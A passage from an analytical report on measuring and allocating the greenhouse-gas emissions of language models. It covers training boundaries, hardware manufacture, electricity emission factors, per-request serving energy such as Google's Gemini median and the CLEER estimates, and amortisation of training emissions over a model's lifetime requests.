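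Evidence from company accounts also suggests that final training runs take up a minority of research computing budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) used new evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Morrison and colleagues, the study found that final runs took 10 to 23% of these budgets at three companies. The percentages are shares of spending, not emissions, and they cover everything a company researched in a period, including models it never released and work that will help later ones. That is the right boundary for a company-wide report. For a single model, someone has to decide which experiments belong to it, and the logs may not contain enough information to do so.

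### Power beyond the GPU

Some reports multiply GPU electricity by PUE, but this leaves out the rest of the server, because PUE only adds energy used outside the computing equipment. The 2025 OLMo study measured GPU power at sub-second intervals and multiplied it by PUE. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues also multiplied by 1.74 to cover main processors, memory, fans and networking. With a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used by the GPUs then counts as 2.09 kilowatt-hours for the data centre.

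This change in method exaggerates the growth between the two projects. The totals are 493 and 4,251 tonnes, a ratio of more than eight. Applying the same factor of 1.74 to the earlier project raises its total to about 840 tonnes and lowers the ratio to about five.

If a developer reserves servers and leaves them idle, no one else can use them, so their electricity belongs in the account. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from the answers that pass a check. During this stage of Olmo 3's training, the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting for new answers, but still drew 130 to 220 watts each. Moshi's account leaves out unused servers, on the assumption that the cloud provider had rented them to other customers. That assumption is reasonable for a shared cluster but not for a dedicated one.

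### Hardware manufacture and the Lucie account

Manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour depend heavily on the equipment's assumed lifetime. The Moshi study assumes four years at 60% use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* assumes ten years, six of intensive computing and four of lighter work, with the machines about 88% busy at present. For a GPU with manufacturing emissions of 164 kg, the first set of assumptions gives 7.8 grams per hour and the second gives 2.1.

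Lucie is an open French language model with 7 billion weights, trained on a newer part of Jean Zay. Its assessment follows AFNOR SPEC 2314, a 2024 framework from the French standards body for measuring and reducing the environmental impact of AI. The team first estimated that this part of Jean Zay emits 417.5 tonnes a year, then divided that by the 11.39 million GPU-hours it delivers to get 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours, so its share is 21.1 tonnes.

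Manufacturing, with small amounts for refrigerant leaks and emergency diesel, makes up 46% of Lucie's total. The share was 22% for BLOOM's final run and 4% for Olmo 3. Lucie's share is high mainly because it used low-carbon electricity, at 21.7 grams per kWh compared with 332 for Olmo 3. Lucie's account also covers more equipment. Storage, power supply and cooling, which an account limited to servers and GPUs would miss, make up more than half of the yearly manufacturing emissions.

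The assessment is thorough about hardware and narrow about activities. It leaves out:

- failed runs and the search for good training settings, which the team says probably makes the result too low by an unknown factor;
- serving the model, which the team plans to cover in a later version;
- the building, which is more than 50 years old, along with maintenance work and staff;
- the independent critical review that ISO standards provide for.

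The 21.1 tonnes is therefore comparable to BLOOM's 50.5, not to its 123.8.

### Which electricity factor to use

Training can take place almost anywhere, so the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the electricity used can outweigh any difference in efficiency. BLOOM's final run used a third more electricity than OPT, a Meta model of about the same size (433 MWh against 324), but emitted about a third as much. The OLMo accounts record 149 MWh and zero emissions for one version of a 7-billion-weight model, trained on a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power. A twin of the model, trained elsewhere, used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes.

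*LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first model of that name, applies the US average of 385 grams of CO2e per kWh to every model it compares. In that paper, BLOOM's 27 tonnes would become about 180. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the results no longer estimate actual emissions. Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing energy and emissions separately, which lets readers make either comparison.

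Emission factors can differ even for the same site. BLOOM's account uses 57 grams per kWh and Lucie's uses 21.7, although both models were trained at Jean Zay. French electricity became cleaner between the two training runs, but the figures also come from different organisations, which may not count the same emissions.

The market-based method can reduce the total to zero. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, the model card (a developer's summary of a model) for a language model with 70 billion weights, gives training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. Meta justifies the zero by saying that it matches all of its electricity use with renewable energy. *Llama 4 Model Card*, a copy of the card for a later model family on the tracking site ConductAtlas, gives 1,999 tonnes location-based and zero market-based, for the same reason.

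The figure of 11,390 tonnes covers 39.3 million GPU-hours, the total for the three models of the earlier Llama 3.1 family. For Llama 3.3, Meta lists 7.0 million GPU-hours and 2,040 tonnes, so using the larger figure for the 70-billion-weight model overstates its emissions more than fivefold. The 2,040 tonnes is probably too low, because Meta counts each GPU at its rated 700 watts, adjusted for PUE, and apparently leaves out the rest of the server. Using the 620 to 649 watts that Morrison and colleagues measured for the same type of GPU during pretraining, together with their factor of 1.74, would raise it by a little over half.

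A market-based emissions figure of zero is appropriate in a corporate report alongside the location-based figure, but it is useless for deciding whether to compress a model. If the operator's clean electricity purchases also cover serving, the market-based method assigns zero electricity emissions to both the original and compressed models, however much electricity each uses.

Marginal factors are harder to apply to training than to serving. Serving can add demand for years, but a training run lasts weeks or months, so its effect falls mainly on existing power plants. Its demand is also uneven. The 2025 OLMo study found that GPU power fell from more than 85% of maximum to about 15% each time the system saved a copy of the model. Morrison and colleagues note that the plants able to follow sudden rises in demand generally burn fossil fuels. An average factor may therefore understate the effect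 of a large run, but none of these studies calculates by how much.

### When training ends

Developers often keep training a model after release to correct its behaviour, make it safer or update its knowledge. Bashir and colleagues describe two ways to account for the emissions from this further training. Suppose that training a model emitted 1,000 tonnes and an update six months later emits 100.

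The developer can treat the updated version as a new model with its own one-time emissions. This keeps the accounts separate, but the reported emissions per request jump on the day of the update, and the developer has to decide how much of the original 1,000 tonnes to assign to the new version. The developer can instead add the update's 100 tonnes to the original 1,000 and spread the total over the remaining use. This avoids the jump, but the developer has to keep a running total and recalculate regularly. No standard specifies which method to use.

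Updates can look negligible if the account covers only their final runs. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, post-training specific to the instruction-following version emitted 1.9 tonnes, compared with 503 for the base model. Post-training specific to the version that reasons at length before answering used 17 times as much energy, mostly to generate practice answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and still emitted only 33 tonnes. But with experiments included, post-training took 21% of the project's GPU-hours, so an update that needs a lot of testing could add substantially to the total emissions.

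When a developer updates a large model, a compressed student model distilled from it does not change. If the student has to reflect the updates, the developer must distil again, repeating the one-time emissions of distillation with every update.

### Three reporting tiers

Bashir and colleagues propose that developers start with what they can report today and extend it in stages. Each of the four choices goes through the same three tiers:

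| Choice | Tier 1: reportable now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Final run | Experiments and data processing | Who counts a base model that others build on |
| Power | Whole system, final run | Whole system, all activities | How to divide power on shared clusters |
| Hardware | Public estimates | Data on the actual equipment | A standard method |
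| Electricity | Yearly average for the local grid | Hourly grid data | Average or marginal, location- or market-based |

Cloud customers can get the Tier 1 data from their provider's emissions dashboard. For activities, Tier 2 mostly means adding up GPU-hours from experiment logs that many teams already keep.

The tiers help separate missing data from disagreement about method. But a single tier describes a whole account poorly, because a study can reach different tiers for different choices. Olmo 3's account, for example, reaches Tier 2 on activities but uses public estimates for hardware and a yearly grid average.

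Tier 1 also has a serious weakness in that it leaves out experiments. According to Bashir and colleagues, ISO 14044 allows a study to exclude only what falls below a threshold, typically 1% of energy or mass, and experiments have far exceeded that in every project measured so far. Comparing two models at Tier 1 would therefore favour whichever developer experimented more before the final run. Bashir and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to state the estimated size of anything they exclude. Developers who have logs of their experiments could meet that request with a multiplier calculated from them, and should publish one from the start.

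### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. Developers who do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. They must give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, but need not publish it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to models already on the market from August 2027. Open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. Lucie's developers place their model outside that class.

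The requirement covers energy, not emissions, and the Act does not specify whether experiments count. A voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 includes a form for reporting training energy in megawatt-hours and the method used to obtain the figure. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report their energy use each year, but only for the whole site, not for individual models.

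Few developers report their models' emissions. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have the emissions field filled in. They had to estimate most of the training emissions of 5,227 popular models, and put the total at about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000.

Training emissions can be estimated from the number of arithmetic operations in training. Dividing that number by a GPU's speed gives GPU-hours, which convert to emissions in the usual way. An error in any input carries through to the result. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, against published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

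## Measuring the emissions of serving each request

Per-request emissions determine how quickly a model's total emissions rise with use. A developer who runs a model can measure them, either on a test machine or on the machines that serve real users. Everyone else has to estimate them for the main commercial models. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another.

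### From a power log to a slope

The developer runs a fixed workload on a test machine, logs the power that the processors draw until it finishes, and multiplies power by time to get energy. Free tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi and Intel's VTuner, which Fernandez and colleagues suggest, can read the power of GPUs and CPUs. The sensors take a reading every few milliseconds, but a single operation in a model can last only microseconds, so Jain, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Transformers*, repeat each operation to measure it. A workload that runs for several minutes avoids the problem.

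One run is not enough, because part of its energy goes on work that does not depend on the number of tokens, such as loading the model. The developer therefore runs several volumes and fits a line. Attieh and colleagues used workloads of 32,000 to 1 million output tokens, ran each setting three times, and fitted a separate line for every model and batch size. Invented numbers show why the line matters:

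| Tokens generated | GPU energy | Energy ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.35 kWh | 0.35 kWh per million |
| 2 million | 0.60 kWh | 0.30 kWh per million |
| 4 million | 1.10 kWh | 0.275 kWh per million |

Each run uses a fixed 0.10 kWh plus 0.25 kWh per million tokens. A developer who ran only the first test and divided its energy by its token count would overestimate the energy per additional token by 40%.

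The 0.25 kWh covers only the GPUs. If the rest of the server adds 40%, machines held in reserve add 10%, and the PUE is 1.1, the data centre uses 0.25 × 1.4 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 0.42 kWh per million tokens. On a grid at 0.4 kg per kWh, that emits 0.17 kg. The total also includes a share of the hardware's manufacturing emissions for the time the job takes.

Idle capacity belongs in the slope only if it grows with traffic, as it does for a large operator who adds reserve machines when demand rises. A small company may instead keep one server on all year for a little-used model. If that server draws 1 kilowatt while idle, it uses close to 8,760 kWh in a mostly idle year, whether the model answers a thousand requests or a hundred thousand. That energy is better entered as a separate yearly amount, and running a compressed model on the same server would save almost none of it.

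### Reading the prompt, writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases: prefill, in which it reads the prompt, and decoding, in which it generates the answer. By default, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that an output token takes three times the energy of an input token. This ratio comes from a 2024 paper on running the two phases on separate machines, not from measurements of today's services.

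Generating the answer takes most of the energy when the prompt is short, but reading the prompt takes most of it when the prompt includes a long document. With the framework's default values, reading 100,000 tokens takes 32 watt-hours and writing a 1,000-token summary takes about 1 watt-hour. These values are simplifications, because the energy for reading the prompt (prefill) grows faster than the prompt's length, and each output token takes more energy when the text before it is longer.

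Caching works in the other direction. While a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token and stores them. If a later request starts with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results and skip most of the reading. This matters a great deal for agents, which send the same instructions and history to the model again at every step. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output:

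- Without caching, the input takes 128 watt-hours and the output 9.6, or about 138 in total.
- If 90% of the input is in the cache and reusing it takes no energy, the total falls to about 22.

An agent's token count alone is therefore a poor guide to its energy use. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* warns that constant factors per token undercount agent workloads, but also that they overstate them when the input is cached. Which error occurs depends on how much of the input the server reuses. In the press release *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), the Swedish AI provider Berget AI describes a method that calculates emissions separately for each request and accounts for whether part of the prompt was cached. The company puts a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 at 0.4 grams of CO2 in Sweden and 3.2 in Texas on identical hardware.

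Energy per request rises roughly in proportion to answer length. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query to a large model, with a median answer of 300 tokens. For reasoning and agent queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, it estimates 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much. The higher estimate is probably still too low, because the throughput data stop at 4,000 output tokens and the calculation assumes constant speed beyond that point, although real systems often slow down. An agent's repeated model calls multiply the energy again, so a slope of energy against answer length measured on chat requests can't be used for agent traffic.

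### Batching and utilisation

Batching usually affects the slope more than any other serving choice. To generate one token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a large model the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. If the processor works on 16 requests at once, it reads the weights once and uses them 16 times.

Suppose a GPU takes 20 milliseconds to generate one token for one request while drawing 400 watts, which uses 8 joules. If it processes 16 requests together, generating one token for each takes 25 milliseconds at 600 watts, or 15 joules in total. Each token then uses about 0.94 joules, less than one-eighth as much, although the GPU draws more power and each user waits slightly longer.

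Increasing the batch size saves less and less energy per request, because the arithmetic eventually takes longer than reading the weights. Memory also limits batch size, since the server has to store intermediate results for every request in the batch. Long conversations fill that memory and leave room for fewer requests, which Oviedo and colleagues give as one reason long queries use so much energy. When traffic is low, such as at three in the morning, there may be no other requests to batch with.

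Google's researchers point out that a compressed model, being smaller, can run in larger batches within the same limit on delay, which further reduces its emissions per request. In Attieh and colleagues' translation tests, however, batching helped the teacher model enough to shrink the student's relative advantage, and it changed the break-even volume by orders of magnitude. Developers should therefore measure both models at the batch sizes they will use in deployment.

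Other serving techniques produce more tokens from the same electricity. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Oviedo and colleagues cite gains of two to three times in tokens per second for this method, and 1.4 to 2.3 times for running prefill and decoding on separate machines. They took these figures from papers with different baselines, and warn that multiplying the best results together would overstate what an operator can achieve.

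### Google's measurement of Gemini prompts

The most complete measurement of a commercial service comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They identified every model behind the text prompts in Google's Gemini apps, including the small supporting models that route and classify requests, and matched each one to the machines that ran it. They logged power at the machines' power supplies, along with the hours when machines stood idle, and divided the energy by the number of prompts over at least a day. For May 2025, the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

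| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Main processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Elsworth and colleagues also repeated the calculation as a typical benchmark would, counting only the AI processors in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, and got 0.10 watt-hours. Part of the difference from their main estimate comes from the narrower boundary. The rest comes from utilisation, since the AI processors alone used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt across all of Google's data centres.

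The study leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection between the user and Google, and it treats networking inside the data centre as negligible. It gives no token counts and does not name the models, so an outsider cannot convert 0.24 watt-hours per prompt to a figure per token without guessing the prompt's length.

Google reports emissions of 0.03 grams per median prompt, using a market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh. Its location-based factor for the same year was 345 grams per kWh, which would triple the total to about 0.09 grams for the same electricity. A developer comparing the per-request emissions of two models should therefore start from the 0.24 watt-hours of electricity that the median prompt uses.

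Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold, implying that it started at about 8 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better utilisation. Emissions fell 44-fold, partly because the market-based emission factor for Google's electricity also fell. That was mainly because Google bought more clean power, since its location-based factor fell by only 6%. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports a 47-fold fall in energy, but that figure is for market-based emissions from electricity.

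The 33-fold fall applies to the product, not to any one model, because Google changed the models behind it during the year and uses distillation to make smaller ones for serving. A developer who keeps the same model in service would gain from better utilisation, and perhaps somewhat from better serving software, but probably would not get most of the factor of 23.

### Why a median cannot be multiplied by volume

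Gemini's total energy use equals the number of prompts times the mean energy per prompt. Using the median of 0.24 watt-hours instead would almost certainly underestimate the total. Elsworth and colleagues write that a small share of prompts, those with many tokens or served by models with low utilisation, uses a disproportionate amount of energy.

Their median is also an unusual one. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by it, and find the model that served the prompt in the middle of the ranking. That model's average is the published figure. Suppose a service uses three models:

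| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.2 Wh |
| Medium | 30% | 1 Wh |
| Large | 10% | 5 Wh |

The middle prompt goes to the small model, so the median is 0.2 watt-hours, while the mean is 0.92. Multiplying the median by a billion prompts gives 0.2 gigawatt-hours, but the true total is 0.92. If the medium model took over some of the small model's traffic, so that each served 45% of prompts, the median would rise fivefold to 1 watt-hour, while the mean would rise by 13% to 1.04. A modest shift in traffic can therefore cause a large rise or fall in such a median.

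Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because extreme prompts vary a lot over time and skew the mean. That is a fair reason to use the median to describe a typical prompt. But they already collect total energy and prompt counts, so Google could also publish the mean without new measurements.

In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the mean energy per query is well above the median. The median query uses 0.31 watt-hours, so a billion queries at the median would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but the simulated total is 0.73 gigawatt-hours. Some of the difference is a factor of 1.31 that they add for spare machines, uneven demand and networking. Without that factor, the mean is about 0.56 watt-hours, 1.8 times the median. If one query in ten is a long reasoning or agent query, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, with about 60% of it from those long queries, while the median hardly changes.

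This problem already affects accounting practice. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its default values from Google's median, an assumed prompt length of about 500 tokens and the three-to-one ratio. The defaults give exactly 0.24 watt-hours for 375 input and 125 output tokens. A company that multiplies them by its token counts will capture the effect of long prompts, but not the higher energy per token of models larger than the one behind Google's median prompt. The framework then multiplies by a PUE of 1.10, although Google's figure already includes cooling and other overheads, so it appears to count them twice. This adds 10%, which is probably much smaller than the error from ignoring model size.

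### Why benchmarks overstate large services

Oviedo and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, estimated energy per query from the speed of a fully loaded server:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

If a server draws 7 kilowatts and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer accounts for 0.15 seconds of its time and uses 0.29 watt-hours, or 0.32 with a PUE of 1.1. One study took speeds for five open models from NVIDIA's published tests and drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. Its median of 0.31 watt-hours comes from the three models with more than 200 billion weights.

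They then compared their results with four well-known published figures. One was a measurement by AI Energy Score, a benchmark that runs models on standard hardware. The others were two estimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a 2023 estimate for ChatGPT by the researcher Alex de Vries.

| Model | Public figure | Oviedo and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh (AI Energy Score) | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
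| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 Wh (IEA) | 0.06 Wh | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh (IEA) | 0.63 Wh | 4 |
| ChatGPT, average query | 2.9 Wh (de Vries) | 0.31 Wh | 9 |

This is the source of their widely quoted conclusion that figures from outside production overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The main reason they give is that these figures are based on serving without batching or specialised software. They had already adjusted the AI Energy Score and IEA figures for the lower numerical precision used in production, so precision does not explain the gap.

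The lower figure in each ratio comes from a simulation, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the general conclusion is well supported. Two sets of measurements of Llama 3.1 70B under realistic loads gave 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours. These are lower than the simulated figure, partly because most such measurements count only the GPUs. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is also close to the median for large models.

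The conclusion applies to large, busy services. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model for a few dozen staff may answer most requests one at a time, so a benchmark without batching could be more accurate for it than Google's figure.

### CLEER: estimating closed models from their speed

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company co-founded by Sasha Luccioni, who led the BLOOM study, released a method called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). It estimates the energy use of models that outsiders cannot measure. The group ran more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion weights, in over 2,400 tests that varied the hardware, the batch size and how the model was spread across processors. The tests processed more than 425 million tokens. For each closed model, the group looks for open models with similar observed performance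 and uses their measured energy to estimate a range.

Gemini needs a separate approach because it runs on Google's own chips, and outsiders have no accessible tool for measuring how much energy those chips use. The group starts from Google's published figure for processor energy and adjusts it for each model's observed performance, so CLEER's Gemini estimates cannot be used to check Google's study.

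The main results compare models and types of use:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- The most capable tier of models used nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight tier.
- A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use.

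In *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Saporiti (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates, but stresses that these are not measurements. Speed is an ambiguous clue to energy use, because a slow model may be large, or its provider may be running it in big batches, which slows each answer but saves energy. Testing many configurations widens the range of estimates to allow for this, but it cannot show which configuration a provider uses.

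Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison leaves out differences in how much the models write. Its default emission factor is also high, at 640 grams per kWh for on-site gas generators. With the default PUE of 1.45, each kilowatt-hour used by the servers emits 928 grams, compared with 376 grams using Google's average PUE of 1.09 and its location-based factor. Readers can change both defaults, and should do so before comparing CLEER's emissions with other estimates.

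### Common errors in the slope

Testing with a batch size of one is the largest of the common errors, and it usually makes the slope (the emissions per request) too high. AI Energy Score does it deliberately, to keep models comparable. Elsworth and colleagues show that published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B range from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kWh, a sixfold difference due to the method. The ranking of two models may also differ in production, because batching does not help every model equally.

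Counting only the processors understates the emissions per request. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and using a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply processor energy by 1.56. Google's data give a factor of 1.72, which includes idle machines. Epoch AI uses 1.82 for the server alone, based on the specifications of an NVIDIA machine, and cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres, for a combined factor of 2.07. By these estimates, uncorrected processor energy is roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

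Using a chip's rated maximum power, often called nameplate power, makes the slope too high. Morrison and colleagues criticised earlier training studies for this, and the error is likely to be larger in serving. Oviedo and colleagues put a busy server's average draw at about 70% of its maximum, so the rated figure would be about 40% too high. An account that used rated GPU power but ignored everything else in the data centre would come out only about 17% too low on Google's multiplier, because the two errors partly cancel.

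The last error is to treat the slope as fixed for a model's life. The slope changes as operators move models to newer chips, improve the serving software and buy cleaner electricity. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a study of models running on local devices such as laptops, found that efficiency rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Only the gain from chips would help a model already in service. CLEER found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, so a newer model does not necessarily have a lower slope.

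If emissions per token change over time, a developer can multiply each period's volume by that period's emissions per token and add up the results. Suppose a compressed model saves 0.2 kg of emissions per million tokens today and serves a billion tokens a year. If that saving per token stays constant, the model saves 600 kg over three years. If the emissions per token of the compressed and original models both halve every year, it saves 200 kg, then 100 kg, then 50 kg, for a total of 350 kg.

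## Spreading training emissions over a model's lifetime use

A developer who wants one life-cycle figure per request has to divide the training emissions among all the requests the model will ever answer. Accountants call this amortisation. In its simplest form, every request carries the same charge:

a = T ÷ N

T is the model's training emissions, on whichever boundary the developer has chosen. N is the number of requests the model serves in its lifetime, and a is the amortised training emissions per request. If serving one more request emits c, the life-cycle figure is a + c, and training's share of it is:

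f = a ÷ (a + c) = T ÷ (T + N × c)

Suppose training emitted T = 1,000 tonnes and each request emits c = 0.1 grams. Spread over 10 billion requests, training adds a = 0.1 grams per request, which is half of the 0.2-gram total. Over 100 billion requests, a falls to 0.01 grams and training's share of the total, f, falls to 9%. Training and serving emissions are equal after T ÷ c requests, which is 10 billion here.

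The share f also determines how much an error in T or N affects the per-request total. A 10% error in either changes the total by roughly 10% of f, which is about 1% if f is 9% and about 9% if f is 90%. A developer can therefore use a rough estimate of f to decide whether N is worth forecasting carefully.

### Training's share at different volumes

The shares that Bashir and colleagues calculated for a frontier model with 45,000 megawatt-hours of training are values of f. In full, with experiments left out on the narrow boundary and included on the wide one, they are:

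| Boundary | 10 million requests a day | 100 million | 2.5 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

They give neither the energy per request nor the lifetime behind these numbers, but both can be estimated by working backwards. If each request uses 0.34 watt-hours and the model is in use for 25 months, or 760 days, then at 100 million requests a day it answers 76 billion requests and uses about 25,900 megawatt-hours. Training's share of the total is then 45,000 ÷ 70,900, or 63%. The same two inputs reproduce every entry in the table to within one percentage point, provided the wide boundary is five times the narrow one, as it was for BLOOM. With 0.35 watt-hours, all eight entries match exactly.

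Other inputs would match too, because the result depends only on the product of lifetime and energy per request. Three years at 0.24 watt-hours per request, Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt, gives almost the same shares. A reader can't tell from the table which lifetime the calculation assumes, which is the kind of unstated choice the paper warns against.

The table also equates shares of energy with shares of emissions, which is right only if training and serving use equally clean electricity. If the model were trained with the French electricity used for BLOOM (57 grams per kWh) and served with electricity at the 2020 US average (429 grams), training's share would fall from 63% to under 20%.

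On these assumptions, serving emissions exceed training emissions above about 170 million requests a day with the narrow boundary and 850 million with the wide one. In the table, f ranges from 2% to 99%, but the paper's conclusion gives 6% to 94%, which leaves out the entire wide-boundary row and the highest volume.

Bashir and colleagues also argue that the main source of error is the lifetime forecast for models with billions of requests and the choice of boundary for models with millions. The formula doesn't support this, because doubling T has the same effect on a as halving N at any volume. The larger error comes from whichever of the two is more uncertain. For BLOOM, the choice of boundary changes T about fivefold. Observed lifetimes differ only about twofold, but daily volume can differ by several orders of magnitude, so N is usually less certain than T.

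### Why N is hard to forecast

A server wears out on a fairly predictable schedule. A model doesn't wear out at all, and its developer retires it when something better appears, often from a competitor. Bashir and colleagues list how long five well-known models stayed in service:

- Claude 2: about 13 months
- Llama 2: about 14 months
- GPT-3.5 Turbo: about 16 months
- GPT-4: about 25 months
- Llama 3: more than 13 months, and still in use

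The evidence for the paper's range of 13 to 25 months is thin. It comes from five models, all from 2023 or early 2024, and the end point is sometimes the model's withdrawal and sometimes the release of its successor. The entry for Llama 3, released in April 2024, seems to date from about May 2025. The model was 27 months old when the paper came out in July 2026, so the top of the range may already be too low.

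Volume is harder to predict than lifetime because it depends on prices, rival products and what other companies build with the model. Bashir and colleagues cite a 55% rise in traffic to ChatGPT after the release of GPT-4o, which they say shifted the training emissions assigned to each request by 40%. A 55% rise in N lowers a by at most 35%, and only if the rise applies to the model's whole life. Traffic to a product can also rise because a new model has replaced the old one, in which case the old model's N stops growing just as the product becomes more popular.

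For open models, nobody can observe N even afterwards. Thousands of organisations may run Llama 3 on their own machines, and none of them reports its usage to Meta. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating N from download counts, samples of traffic or surveys, and treating the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Download counts are probably the weakest of these, because a single download may serve anywhere from zero to a billion requests.

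### Estimate, revise, reconcile

Since no one can know when training ends how many requests a model will serve, Bashir and colleagues propose that developers treat the training emissions assigned to each request as provisional. At release, the developer makes a cautious forecast of total requests from the lifetimes of similar models and its own capacity plans, and publishes its assumptions. Every quarter or year, it revises the forecast using actual traffic and applies the new rate to later requests. When the model retires, the developer divides the training emissions by the number of requests served and corrects its earlier published figures.

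An invented example shows why the last step is necessary. Training emitted 1,000 tonnes, and the developer expects 10 billion requests over two years, so a starts at 0.1 grams. In the first year the model serves only 2 billion requests, which carry 200 tonnes between them. The developer now expects 4 billion in total and has two ways to revise the rate:

- It can divide the full 1,000 tonnes by the new forecast, which gives 0.25 grams. The remaining 2 billion requests then carry 500 tonnes, and 300 tonnes never reach any request.
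- It can divide the remaining 800 tonnes by the remaining 2 billion requests, which gives 0.4 grams. All the emissions reach a request, but second-year users carry four times as much as first-year users for the same service.

Bashir and colleagues don't say which rate they mean. The final reconciliation corrects both by assigning 0.25 grams to every request. It also corrects overcounting. If the model had served 20 billion requests at 0.1 grams each, its users would have reported 2,000 tonnes for a model that emitted 1,000.

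The drawback is that customers may have published their own emissions reports long before the model retires. A company that used the model in its first year would have to multiply its reported training emissions by two and a half or leave an error in its accounts. Publishing low, central and high values of a from the start would make the correction less surprising. LCA practitioners already use scenarios instead of a single estimate for products whose use lies in the future.

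### OLMo 2 7B: a small model with few users

The frontier model in Bashir and colleagues' table needs about 130 billion requests before serving overtakes the final training run. Smaller models need fewer, but they also tend to have far fewer users. The case study of OLMo 2 7B by Fernandez and colleagues takes a batch of processed requests as the functional unit:

emissions per batch = serving emissions + manufacturing emissions × (hours used ÷ hardware lifetime) + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime inferences

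One study took training emissions from the published OLMo accounts, estimated serving emissions from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and assumed that a GPU lasts four years. For a little-used model, the training share makes up nearly all of the emissions per batch. As use grows, the total per batch approaches the emissions of serving one batch. The study found that serving emissions overtake training emissions after billions of requests, well before the tens of billions at which the model's lifespan stops mattering much.

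Emissions per inference become stable only at volumes well beyond the point where serving and training emissions are equal. At ten times that volume, training still adds a tenth to the serving emissions, and misestimating N, the number of inferences over the model's lifetime, by a factor of two changes the total per inference by 5 to 10%.

Fernandez and colleagues also compared ordinary serving with serving in large batches. Batching lowers emissions per request at every volume, but it raises training's share of the total. If it cuts c to a quarter, the model has to answer four times as many requests before serving emissions exceed training emissions. Developers who serve a model very efficiently therefore have more reason to estimate T and N accurately.

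When a model is retired early, its GPUs go on to other work, and the rest of their manufacturing emissions are counted toward that work. The training emissions stay with the retired model unless someone builds another model from it.

### Mistral's combined total

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) describes a life-cycle assessment of its large language model Mistral Large 2. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies reviewed the study. The assessment includes hardware manufacture and uses location-based factors for electricity.

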